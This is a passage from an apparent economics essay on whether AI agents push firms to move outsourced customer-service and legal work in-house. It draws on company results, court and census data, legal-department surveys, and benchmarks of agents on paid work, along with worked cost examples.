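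TP attributes this to faster automation, which reduced volumes, and to stronger competition. Lower volumes suggest that the platforms now screen more posts with their own software before any reach an outside moderator, because automating TP's own moderation work would not have changed the number of posts clients sent it. TP doesn't say who runs the software, but this is probably a large case of clients bringing contracted work in-house. Moderation is well suited to this because each decision is short and the platform already owns the rules, the posts and the record of past decisions, so it has little to buy from the supplier.

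Customer care, the largest part of TP's business, by contrast grew by a low single-digit percentage in the first half of 2026, and back-office work grew faster. AI does not explain all of the weakness in TP's sales. TP says that clients also moved work to cheaper countries at an accelerating rate, which reduces its revenue even when the amount of work stays the same.

There is little sign yet that TP needs less labor for each euro of sales. Staff costs were 71% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 69% a year earlier. If the €109 million that TP spent on restructuring was mostly severance pay and counted as staff costs, the share would have been about the same as a year earlier without it. TP had more than 1,100 AI projects running by the end of June and about 1,400 by the end of September. High wage inflation in Latin America may be offsetting some of the savings from these projects.

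Concentrix, TP's American rival, had a similar year. Its sales fell 1.2% to $2.45 billion in the quarter that StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) covers, and its forecast for the next quarter was 3.3% below analysts' expectations. It reported an operating loss equal to 37% of revenue, even though its adjusted earnings beat expectations. The gap probably reflects a large one-off accounting charge, such as a write-down of past acquisitions, rather than a collapse in current business.

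Companies that sell IT services have fared better, although acquisitions inflate some of their growth figures. Capgemini (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of €6.07 billion, up 11.7% at constant exchange rates, but part of that growth came from buying WNS, a large business-process outsourcer, in October 2025. New orders rose by only 3.4%.

Nasscom, India's technology industry body, estimated that the country's technology companies had revenue of $282.6 billion in the year to March 2025 and employed 5.8 million people, 126,000 more than a year earlier. The employment total includes staff in offices that foreign companies run for themselves, so it overstates contracted labor. The largest Indian supplier, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs. Its headcount then fell by almost 20,000 in one quarter, to 593,314. The chief executive, K.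 Krithivasan, blamed mismatched skills and denied that AI had made the workers unnecessary. Infosys, a competitor, added about 8,000 people in the same quarter.

Accenture's revenue grew by 7% to $69.7 billion in the year to August 2025, but its headcount fell from 791,000 to 779,000 in the last three months of that year as the company dismissed people it didn't think it could retrain. Like the TCS cuts, this is consistent with clients buying as much as before from a supplier that employs fewer people.

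### Charging by the case

A supplier that bills for its workers' time earns less when an AI agent saves some of it. Suppose a furniture retailer sends an outsourcing company 10,000 customer queries a month. The company's staff resolve four queries an hour, and for each hour it charges the retailer $12 and pays the staff $8. The company then introduces an agent that resolves 6,000 of the queries at a cost of $0.50 each. The other 4,000 are harder, so staff resolve only three an hour.

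| Per month | Billed by the hour, no agent | Billed by the hour, with agent | Billed at $2.40 a case, with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 2,500 | 1,333 | 1,333 |
| Retailer pays | $30,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 |
| Supplier's wage bill | $20,000 | $10,667 | $10,667 |
| Supplier's AI bill | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Left for overheads and profit | $10,000 | $2,333 | $10,333 |

A supplier that bills by the hour has a strong incentive not to use the AI agent. If the supplier instead charges $2.40 per resolved case and uses the agent, the retailer gets a 20% discount and the supplier is slightly better off. Human work falls by almost half, but the retailer still buys the same service from the supplier, so the firm boundary hasn't moved. The lower price also means the retailer would need a higher volume of cases to gain from doing all the work itself.

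The retailer could instead handle the easy queries in-house by running the agent itself for $3,000, and leave the 4,000 hard cases with the supplier, paid by the hour, for $16,000. The total is $19,000, which is cheaper than the supplier's offer as long as setting up and maintaining the agent adds less than $5,000 a month.

Software companies adopted this kind of pricing early. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved query. TP says that its outcome-based work and back-office services together bring in more than 15% of its revenue and are growing at a mid-single-digit rate. TP's outcome-based work consists of sales, debt collection and customer retention, where payment by results is much older than AI agents, so the figure is weak evidence that ordinary customer support has moved to payment per case.

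Payment per case also brings back the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because the supplier gains from closing cases whether or not it has solved them. A customer who gives up on a chatbot can look the same in the records as one who got an answer. The retailer can refuse to pay if the customer comes back within a week, but then the two sides have to agree on what counts as the same problem. *How Solution Providers Are Putting AI Agents To Work* (Millward, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley regards how to define and verify outcomes as a key open question for these contracts.

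Suppliers are also selling agents to clients that can't build their own. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, told Millward that it was seeing rapid growth in "managed service 2.0", in which it runs parts of a client's operations with AI agents. Corsica Technologies, an IT services company with about 200 employees, builds agents for clients' personnel, finance and accounting departments because the clients often lack the capacity to do so, according to its president. PwC's clients have outsourced more of their work, while Corsica's may end up with in-house agents if their own staff direct and check them after Corsica builds them. Both companies benefit commercially from these claims, and neither gave figures for how much work is involved.

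### Companies that replaced people with agents

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of an in-house AI agent taking over contracted labor. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time human agents, cut the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to under two, and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%. It expected the assistant to increase profit by $40 million that year.

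Most of the people whose work the assistant took over were employed by the several large outsourcing companies that supplied Klarna's customer service, so Klarna could shrink the work by ordering less of it. Klarna calculated the figure of 700 jobs by converting chats into jobs, and it doesn't measure how many people the suppliers dismissed or moved to other clients. No outsider checked the figures on speed or repeat inquiries, and Klarna, which was about to sell shares to the public, wanted to look like a leader in AI.

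In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, although many accounts treat the change as a reversal. In November 2025 Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna had decided that it needed more people alongside the assistant, but there is no sign that it sent routine chats back to its suppliers.

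In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers were the bank's own employees, and their union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs had not been redundant and let the workers stay. Nobody published the call records, but the bank's concession makes the union's account more believable.

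The bank's case differs from Klarna's partly because the bank employed the workers directly. Its staff had a union and could challenge the redundancies before a tribunal. A supplier's staff usually can't challenge the client in this way, and the client can reduce its order without giving anyone a reason. Mistaken cuts to contracted labor are therefore less likely to become public, so the known reversals probably understate how often AI agents perform worse than expected in outsourced work.

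Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had let the company reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of them to other jobs. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the *Wall Street Journal* the same year that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in its personnel department, while the company hired more programmers and salespeople. These workers were employees, so neither company brought contracted work in-house. Both companies sell AI agents, so they had a reason to present the results favorably.

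Of these companies, only Klarna clearly brought contracted work in-house. Four cases can't show how common this is, especially since companies tend to announce successes and unions tend to publicize failures.

### The claim that cancelled contracts produced the savings

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA, claims that 95% of organizations got no return from generative AI. It found that the companies that did benefit saved most clearly by spending less on outside firms, with few cuts to their own staff. Ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing saved $2 million to $10 million a year, according to the report. It also reports a 30% cut in spending on creative and content agencies, and savings of $1 million a year on outsourced risk checks at financial companies.

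If this is typical, companies replace contracted labor before they replace employees, but the sample is too weak to establish that it is typical. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects between January and June 2025. People who attend such conferences are not a random sample of managers, and the report doesn't state how many companies the savings figures are based on or show the cancelled contracts. Project NANDA also has an interest in the subject because it develops infrastructure for AI agents.

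Savings on outsourcing may seem "clearest" partly because they are easier to measure. A company that cancels a $3 million contract sees the saving in its accounts the next month, but if an agent saves each of 500 employees three hours a week, the accounts may show no saving because the company still pays the same salaries. Outsourcing would therefore rank first in interviews about measurable savings even if AI saved as much time inside the firm. Some of the cancelled contracts may also have been replaced by contracts with software companies that run the agents, in which case the company only changed suppliers.

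The finding is compatible with growth in the Philippines. If 200 companies each cancelled $5 million of outsourcing there, the industry would lose $1 billion, or 2.5% of its 2025 revenue. IBPAP expects revenue to rise by more than twice that amount in 2026. Klarna's experience and the fall in TP's moderation business fit the finding. The steady growth in TP's customer care business, however, suggests that cancelled contracts were still the exception in mid-2026.

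### Whether offshored work will come home

Companies sent routine work to countries such as the Philippines and India mainly because wages there are low. An AI agent costs about the same anywhere, so low wages give no advantage on the queries it can resolve. The retailer in the example pays $0.50 for those queries whether someone supervises the agent in Manila or Ohio. This suggests that as agents improve, routine work will return to the client's country, though with far fewer people doing it.

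The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer-service case, more than many offshore workers cost today, according to Human Resources Director. At that price, the outsourcer in the example would go back to people, whose wages come to $2 per ordinary query. For the prediction to come true, the cost would have to reach three times what Intercom charged in 2023. That could happen if AI companies stop selling below cost, or if agents take on longer and harder cases, though people would also cost more for those cases. Cheaper models would make the forecast wrong.

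Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamas, economists at IESE Business School in Spain, think AI's effect on offshoring depends on how capable the agents are. IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) summarizes their work. In their model, rich countries specialize in solving hard problems and have most of the computing power for AI, while poorer countries specialize in routine tasks. If agents know only as much as a routine worker, poorer countries can use them as additional workers. The most knowledgeable people in those countries then move up to problem-solving, and the pattern of specialization weakens or even reverses. If agents know as much as experts, rich countries gain a large supply of artificial problem-solvers, which increases demand for routine work in poorer countries to support them.

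The second result is surprising, because better AI leads to more offshoring. It holds only if people still do the routine work, though an agent with an expert's knowledge could presumably do much of it too. The two economists recognize that autonomous AI may replace the least knowledgeable workers. Their model fits a period when computing power is scarce and companies reserve it for the most valuable problems. If computing becomes cheap enough to answer a question about a late delivery, companies lose that reason to send the question abroad.

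The work that people do is still moving to low-wage countries. TP reported that offshoring accelerated in the first half of 2026, and named Egypt as a fast-growing destination and India as a strong market. This is to be expected while agents can handle only part of a process and people have to finish the rest. US politics may slow this shift. Punongbayan points to a bipartisan bill in Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and to proposals by the US communications regulator to bring call centers back. Either could make clients postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect, and anyone looking only at job totals might then blame AI for the slowdown.

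Companies can also move work abroad without contracting it out. According to Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov, foreign companies had more than 1,700 offices of their own in India in the 2024 fiscal year, with about 1.9 million employees. If an American bank takes its accounts processing away from an Indian supplier and gives it to AI agents supervised by its own staff in Bangalore, the work is now in-house but still offshore. The bank could instead bring work back to the United States and keep it outsourced, for example by moving it from Manila to an AI-equipped outsourcer in Texas.

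## Legal work: in-house departments, outside firms and self-representation

Customer support is mostly routine, so it is a poor guide to whether clients will take over work they buy for its expertise. Law is a better test, because American court records, census surveys and law firms' accounts show who does the work. Zhang and colleagues combined these sources and found that many more individuals now go to court without a lawyer, but companies had not clearly moved legal work to their own staff. The researchers work for micro1, which publishes legal-AI benchmarks, but their findings on courts, employment and law-firm revenue don't depend on those benchmarks.

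### People who go to court without a lawyer

From fiscal 2005 to 2022, between 9.5% and 12.1% of federal civil cases brought by people other than prisoners had at least one party without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, which covers most of ChatGPT's first year. It then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. These figures cover 89 of the 94 federal districts. Zhang and colleagues left out four territories and northern Florida, where several hundred thousand short-form complaints about 3M earplugs, mostly from people without lawyers, far outnumbered all other cases.

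Something other than AI might have caused the rise, such as a change in filing fees or in how clerks record cases. To allow for this, the researchers used difference-in-differences, with prisoners' petitions in the same districts as the comparison. Prisoners presumably have little access to chatbots, and more than 90% already represented themselves. A change in fees or recording should affect both groups in a district, so it should not alter the difference between them. From 2022 to fiscal 2025, the share of self-represented cases rose by 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners.

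That estimate is larger than the plain rise of 5.2 points because the prisoners' share fell. It had been falling by about 0.2 points a year for a decade, so the gap between the groups would probably have changed even without AI. Adjusting for that trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points. Leaving out any single district barely changes the result. However, the estimate for fiscal 2024 was only 1.5 points, so most of the effect appeared in one year.

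The types of case offer better evidence that AI was responsible. Self-representation rose most where a plaintiff has to write a long complaint.

| Type of case | Plaintiffs without a lawyer, 2010–2022 average | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other claims under federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
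| Social Security appeals | 6.4% | 4.0% |

In Social Security appeals, the law caps representatives' fees, so claimants have less reason to represent themselves. Filings did not rise in California's small-claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form and lawyers are not allowed to appear.

Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, self-represented cases in the 89 districts rose from about 22,000 to 41,000, but cases with lawyers on both sides also rose, from about 169,000 to 205,000, so self-representation did not clearly take cases from lawyers. The researchers' model of an individual's choice explains how both can rise. Suppose a lawyer costs $8,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person acting alone wins 35% of the time and puts $5,000 worth of effort into the paperwork. AI cuts that effort to $1,000 worth. The table shows the expected gain from each choice.

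| Value of the claim | Hire a lawyer | Act alone, no AI | Act alone, with AI | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | −$3,200 | −$2,200 | $1,800 | The person sues instead of giving up |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | The person no longer hires a lawyer |
| $40,000 | $16,000 | $9,000 | $13,000 | Nothing |

Only the $20,000 claim takes work away from a lawyer. Households' inflation-adjusted spending on legal services was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, which suggests that many of the new cases resemble the $8,000 claim. But spending had already jumped in 2021, so AI can't explain most of the increase.

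Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often, so acting without a lawyer may also go badly. An individual with a small claim may accept that risk because the alternative is to drop the claim, but a company that already has a competent law firm gives up more by switching to AI.

### Lawyers on company payrolls

A corporation can't appear in federal court without a lawyer, but that lawyer can be an employee. Zhang and colleagues used the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey of households, to see where lawyers work. Among lawyers employed by private organizations, 22.8% worked outside the legal-services industry in 2010, 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Most of the rise came between 2013 and 2016, long before generative AI, and a change in how the survey classified industries may account for some of it.

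The 29.0% figure is about 3 points below the level projected from the growth of the 2010s, but about 2 points above the level projected from the flatter trend of 2016 to 2022. These figures exclude law-firm partners and self-employed lawyers. Including them puts the in-house share at 19.8% in 2019 and 21.2% in 2024, which is a somewhat larger rise but still shows no clear acceleration after 2022.

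A further comparison was made within each of 42 states, so that a boom in one state's economy would not distort the result. The number of in-house lawyers per law-firm lawyer was about 4% higher in 2024 than in 2019. Given the margin of error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 14%.

Industries where more businesses use AI did not add in-house lawyers any faster. Across 19 industries, each extra percentage point of businesses using AI was associated with 0.4% fewer in-house lawyers, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The test is weak because its margin of error is so wide that 10 points more AI use could raise or lower an industry's number of in-house lawyers by a fifth. It also counts a business as using AI if anyone there does, even if the legal department doesn't. Together, the employment figures make a dramatic shift by 2024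 unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

Companies can also bring legal work in-house without hiring anyone. Suppose a furniture chain has four lawyers, and AI saves each of them an hour and a half a week. That frees about 300 hours a year, enough to take over the 150 two-hour contract reviews that an outside firm used to do. The chain now does all of its reviews in-house with the same four lawyers. The law firm loses about a sixth of one lawyer's yearly hours, so its headcount probably doesn't change either.

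Many legal departments seem to be planning for something like this. The Association of Corporate Counsel, the professional body for in-house lawyers, surveyed 1,049 chief legal officers and found that 63% expected their headcount to stay the same, while 36% were already deploying generative AI (ACC, 2026). The employment data also end in 2024, before agents could do much legal work. Even in October 2026, the best system fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks on one benchmark of legal agents, up from about 7% in May.

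Companies already had a strong financial reason to do legal work themselves. In a survey of 395 legal departments, ACC (2025) put the median cost of an in-house lawyer at $139 an hour in pay and benefits, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. Standard rates exceed $1,000 an hour at the most expensive law firms and are roughly $600 at others. Companies still hire these firms, so hourly cost is not the only factor in their decision.

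Legal departments still buy outside help because much of the work they send out is specialized or irregular. More than 90% of the departments in the ACC survey handled contract management, compliance and regulatory work at least partly in-house, in both 2021 and 2025. For intellectual property, 73% used outside counsel. Much of the routine, recurring work that best suits an agent is therefore already done inside the company. AI can help in-house lawyers take back the overflow they send to outside firms, but a rare patent dispute still falls far below the threshold for doing the work in-house.

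### Higher prices on the same hours

The 100 US law firms with the highest revenue, known as the Am Law 100, earned 13% more in 2025 than in 2024. At the 50 of them for which Zhang and colleagues had data, billable hours rose by only 0.1% and rates rose by about 9%. Revenue probably grew faster than hours and rates combined because the revenue figures also cover the other 50 firms, foreign offices and fixed fees. Midsize firms reported about 5% more hours in the second half of 2025.

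Clients seem to have sent more of their routine and moderately complex work to cheaper firms. The researchers' model predicts that losing such price-sensitive work can lead a premium firm to raise its price. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 hours each of routine and high-stakes work at $1,000 an hour, and each hour costs it $600. If it charged $1,100, it would lose 40% of the routine hours and 5% of the high-stakes hours. Its profit would fall from $800,000 to $775,000, so it keeps its price at $1,000 while it still has the routine work.

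A cheaper rival then uses AI to improve its service and takes 800 of the routine hours. The premium firm's profit drops to $480,000. Charging $1,100 would now raise profit to $535,000, because the firm has few price-sensitive hours left to lose, but the firm would still be worse off than before the rival arrived. This can explain higher prices but not a 13% rise in revenue, which also requires growing demand for the firm's services.

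A firm's average hourly rate can rise even if no client pays a higher rate. If the firm sells 600 hours at $1,200 and 400 at $700, the average is $1,000. If half the $700 hours then go to another firm, the average rises to $1,075. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use their data to separate this change in the mix of work from an increase in the price of comparable work, or to determine how much AI contributed to either.

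The timing gives little support to AI as the main cause. By 2025, large firms' billable hours in corporate work, litigation and employment law were 6% to 9% above their 2019 level, while hours in tax, bankruptcy and patents were 4% to 15% below it. Much of this gap already existed in 2022. The decline in patents and tax began before AI, but someone looking only at 2025 could mistake it for an effect of AI because AI scores relatively well in those areas.

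There is somewhat better evidence that cheaper firms have more reason to adopt AI. Zhang and colleagues matched the finances of 41 large firms with a survey-based ranking by junior lawyers of how well each firm had integrated AI. Firms in the top tier for AI integration earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, against $1.61 million in the lowest tier. This fits the idea that firms competing on price need the savings most.

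Some outside law firms may also be using fewer people on each job. LegalReader's *Brightflag Report Reveals Shrinking Outside Counsel Team Sizes in AI-impacted Practice Areas* (2026) describes billing records in which firms put smaller teams on lawsuits and mergers. Brightflag, which sells software for managing legal bills, attributes this to AI and pressure for efficiency. Smaller teams could mean that clients have taken over part of the work, or that firms need fewer lawyers for the same work.

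Companies' total purchases from law firms do not show a large-scale shift to in-house work. In census data adjusted for changes in legal prices, law firms' revenue from business customers was almost exactly on its pre-pandemic trend in 2023 and 5.5% above it in 2025. Some companies may have brought work in-house during those years, but new demand for law firms more than replaced that work.

### Surveys of corporate legal departments

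In surveys, most legal departments report taking work back from outside firms. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report*, published in October 2026, surveyed 300 American in-house legal professionals. Of those whose teams use law firms, 54% said they already sent out less work because of AI, and another 44% expected to within a year. *9 in 10 in-house legal teams move or consider moving work* (Taylor, 2026) surveyed 750 people who control legal budgets at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue and found that 56% were moving work in-house. Thomson Reuters' *5 critical insights from the 2026 State of the US Legal Market* reports that nearly two-thirds of general counsel are bringing more work in-house.

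The companies behind these surveys have a commercial interest in the results. Everlaw sells software to legal departments, and Thomson Reuters sells them research and AI tools. Axiom, which surveyed 750 budget holders, supplies lawyers on flexible contracts, and it found that 89% of respondents were moving or considering moving work to "flexible talent". A company that moves work from a law firm to an Axiom lawyer is still buying contracted labor.

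An earlier Axiom survey combined work going in-house with work going to alternative legal service providers, which are outside companies that do legal work more cheaply than law firms (Robbie, 2026, *Law firms on notice*). Axiom's publicity for the survey, *80% of In-House Teams Plan to Bring Law Firm Work Back In-House*, nevertheless suggests that the work will move in-house. More than half of the departments planned to move up to a quarter of their law-firm work within two years, a range that would include a department planning to move only 2%.

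Other surveys from the same year suggest that legal departments are using more outside help. Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that 47% of general counsel and chief legal officers relied on outside providers to handle growing work and risk, up from 32% a year earlier, while 39% relied on AI. Law360's *61% Of GCs Boosting Budget For Outside Counsel In 2026* reports that most general counsel planned to spend more on law firms. The ACC's survey of chief legal officers found that the use of outside counsel to cope with new regulation had risen sharply.

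Budgets are more informative than plans. Global Legal Post's *Global corporate legal spend as a percentage of revenue falls* gives results from the ACC's 2026 survey of 576 legal departments. The last two rows of the table are products of the survey's figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal spending as a share of company revenue | 0.53% | 0.43% |
| Outside counsel's share of legal spending | 45% | 47% |
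| Outside counsel, as a share of company revenue | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| Other legal spending, mostly in-house | 0.29% | 0.23% |

Relative to revenue, companies spent less on law firms in 2026, but they cut spending on their own legal departments even more. This comparison is rough because it combines a median with an average, and different companies answered the survey each year. Changes in who answers have misled readers before. The in-house share of legal spending rose from 50% in 2021 to 55% in 2025, partly because more small companies, which do more of their legal work themselves, took part in 2025. Among companies with revenue above $20 billion, the outside share rose by 2 percentage points over those four years.

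In-house lawyers are also each supporting more employees. Major, Lindsey & Africa's *Total Legal Spend by Company Revenue Hits Six-Year Low In 2026* (2026), a release from the recruitment firm that runs the survey with the ACC, reports a median of 367 company employees per in-house lawyer, up from 300 in 2021. AI may have made this possible, or the lawyers may just be overworked.

These results are compatible with the claim that over half of departments send out less work because of AI, since the surveys count departments, not hours. If 54% of equally large departments each sent out 10% less work, the total would fall by 5.4%. With law firms' rates up 9%, companies would still pay them about 3% more. Even if AI reduces the work a department sends out, the amount can still rise from last year if new regulations or lawsuits add enough work. Large firms' hours suggest that the cuts have been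 small or that new work has offset them, since demand for litigation and employment lawyers was still strong in the third quarter of 2026.

The work that law firms lose to in-house teams will probably be the least specialized. Pasternak (2026), in *New Research*, reports that Everlaw's chief legal officer, Gloria Lee, expects firms to lose mainly tasks for which clients need extra labor more than expertise. Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms* describes a survey from a year earlier that is consistent with this view. In that survey, 78% of in-house lawyers saw a chance to take back drafting, 71% contract management and 62% research, but only 29% saw a chance to take back parts of mergers or litigation.

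Some legal departments may gain from AI without moving any work in-house. Above the Law's *Corporate Legal Departments Are Done Subsidizing Biglaw's Business Model* (2026) describes departments that planned to use their AI investments both to take work back from law firms and to press the firms for different fee arrangements. A law firm that believes a client could do its own contract reviews has reason to offer a discount, and the client then has less reason to do the reviews itself. In Everlaw's survey, 69% of respondents reported moderate or significant savings from their outside firms' use of AI.

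## Tests of AI agents on paid work, and the cost of checking them

A company considering replacing a supplier with an agent needs to know how often the agent's work will be good enough to use, and how much checking that work will cost. Spending records and surveys of legal departments contain neither figure. Researchers have measured how often agents' work is usable by giving them jobs that clients or employers had already paid people to do. The cost of checking gets much less attention, although it can determine whether a capable agent saves any money.

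### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the test closest to contracted labor. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. It has 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields that include 3D modeling, architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work without help. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

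Many of these jobs are large. The freelancers needed a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) (roughly, "AI's work rankings"), a Chinese report on the index's July 2026 update. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the November figure from Anthropic's comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, so a firm using either would have got about half as many usable deliveries as with Claude Fable 5.2.

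The July scores also depended on the software around the model. CAIS paired the agent that did the work with a critic agent, which opened the files, took screenshots and compared them with the brief as a demanding client would. The critic sent the work back until it found nothing more to fix or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 cost more to run. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

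A firm cannot easily guess which projects an agent will get right. In July, agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. According to Scale AI, the few successes at launch were mostly audio and images made from scratch, such as sound effects and logos, along with some reports and data work. Agents did badly when they had to edit existing material or follow a precise brief with many steps. Fable 5's ring design looked much better than older models' attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude.

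### Professional documents and legal work

OpenAI's GDPval covers work closer to what accountants, consultants and office staff produce. Professionals from 44 occupations turned their own work into tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average and occasionally several weeks. A task can include up to 38 reference files. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. They consider style and format as well as correctness.

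Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval, but AI's effects on the economy were still muted. At that time, no agent could complete more than about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Stronger models have come out since. Part of the gap between the two benchmarks probably comes from the kind of work they test, since GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve 72 types of file. This fits what happened on freelance marketplaces, where demand for writing fell early and demand for video and animation kept growing.

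The two tests also measure different things. An expert may prefer an AI's report because it is clearer, even if it has an error that would make a client send it back. A firm therefore can't infer from GDPval's win rate how many deliveries it could use without changes.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, has a stricter test, the Legal Agent Benchmark. When the model evaluator Vals AI ran it in October 2026, the best model fully passed about a quarter of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues report. Full passes are rare partly because missing one requirement fails the whole task. If a task had 20 requirements and an agent met each one 93% of the time, it would meet all 20 on only about 23% of tasks. A lawyer might need just a few minutes to fix a draft that missed one requirement, but would first have to find the mistake.

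Scores are higher on tasks that experts write for a test. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour assignments in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews an earlier version of this test together with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to accompany real usefulness, but they warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole professional job. This limitation matters less for freelance piecework, which is usually just as self-contained, than for a payroll contract or a lawsuit.

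### An employee's standard and a contractor's

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether agents could do its staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for employees, with a score of 100% meaning that it could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result.

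In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but again none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

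One mistake from the October round shows how much work checking can take. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone reading only the write-up could easily have believed this, because the error was in the experiment's set-up.

In November, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center. This is the more relevant standard for the make-or-buy decision. When a firm buys an analysis, its own staff usually still choose the question, judge the answer and fit it into a larger piece of work. If an employee does the analysis, the firm expects that employee to do some of this too. An agent can therefore be good enough to replace a contractor but not the employee who manages the contractor.

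This would help explain why firms might cut contracted labor before their own staff. However, the evidence comes from only one task at one organization, and Epoch's staff are unusually well placed to judge an AI's work. A furniture shop that hires a contractor because nobody on its staff understands data centers could not tell whether the agent's work was as good as a contractor's.

Epoch also now partly automates one task, making basic charts. It removed this task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. The instructions for such a chart are clear, and a person can quickly see whether it is right.

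### When trying an agent first pays

Suppose a firm pays a contractor $500 for a job. An agent can attempt it for $10, and checking the result takes $60 of staff time. If the check finds a problem, the firm still pays the contractor the full $500 to do the job. A $10 attempt is realistic for a modest job. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), $10 pays for an agent to read a million tokens (pieces of words) and write 50,000.

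The firm spends $70 on every attempt and saves $500 whenever it can use the result. Trying the agent first therefore pays if the agent succeeds more than 14% of the time (70/500). An agent that fails on five jobs out of six would still save the firm a little money.

That changes if the check can miss something. Suppose that 5% of attempts contain an error that nobody notices until it has cost the firm $5,000. This adds an average of $250 to each attempt, so the total is $320 and the agent now has to pass the check 64% of the time. In general,

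required success rate = (attempt + check + expected loss from unnoticed errors) / contractor's price.

In the table every attempt costs $10, and "success" means that the work passes the check, including any work with a hidden error.

| Situation | Contractor's price | Check | Expected loss from unnoticed errors | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check catches every error | $500 | $60 | $0 | 14% |
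| 5% chance of an unnoticed $5,000 error | $500 | $60 | $250 | 64% |
| A more careful check cuts that chance to 1% | $500 | $150 | $50 | 42% |
| 5% chance of an unnoticed $500 error | $500 | $60 | $25 | 19% |
| As in the second row, but the contractor charges less | $300 | $60 | $250 | 107% |

In the third row, spending $90 more on checking prevents $200 in losses. In the last row, the agent can't save money even if every attempt passes, because the contractor's price has fallen too low. A contractor who uses AI to lower the price can therefore keep the work without producing anything better.

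The example assumes that the contractor makes no mistakes. If 2% of the contractor's jobs contained an unnoticed $5,000 error, buying the work would cost $600 on average, and the required rate in the second row would fall from 64% to 53%. The firm may be able to recover some of its losses from the contractor, which would raise the required rate again.

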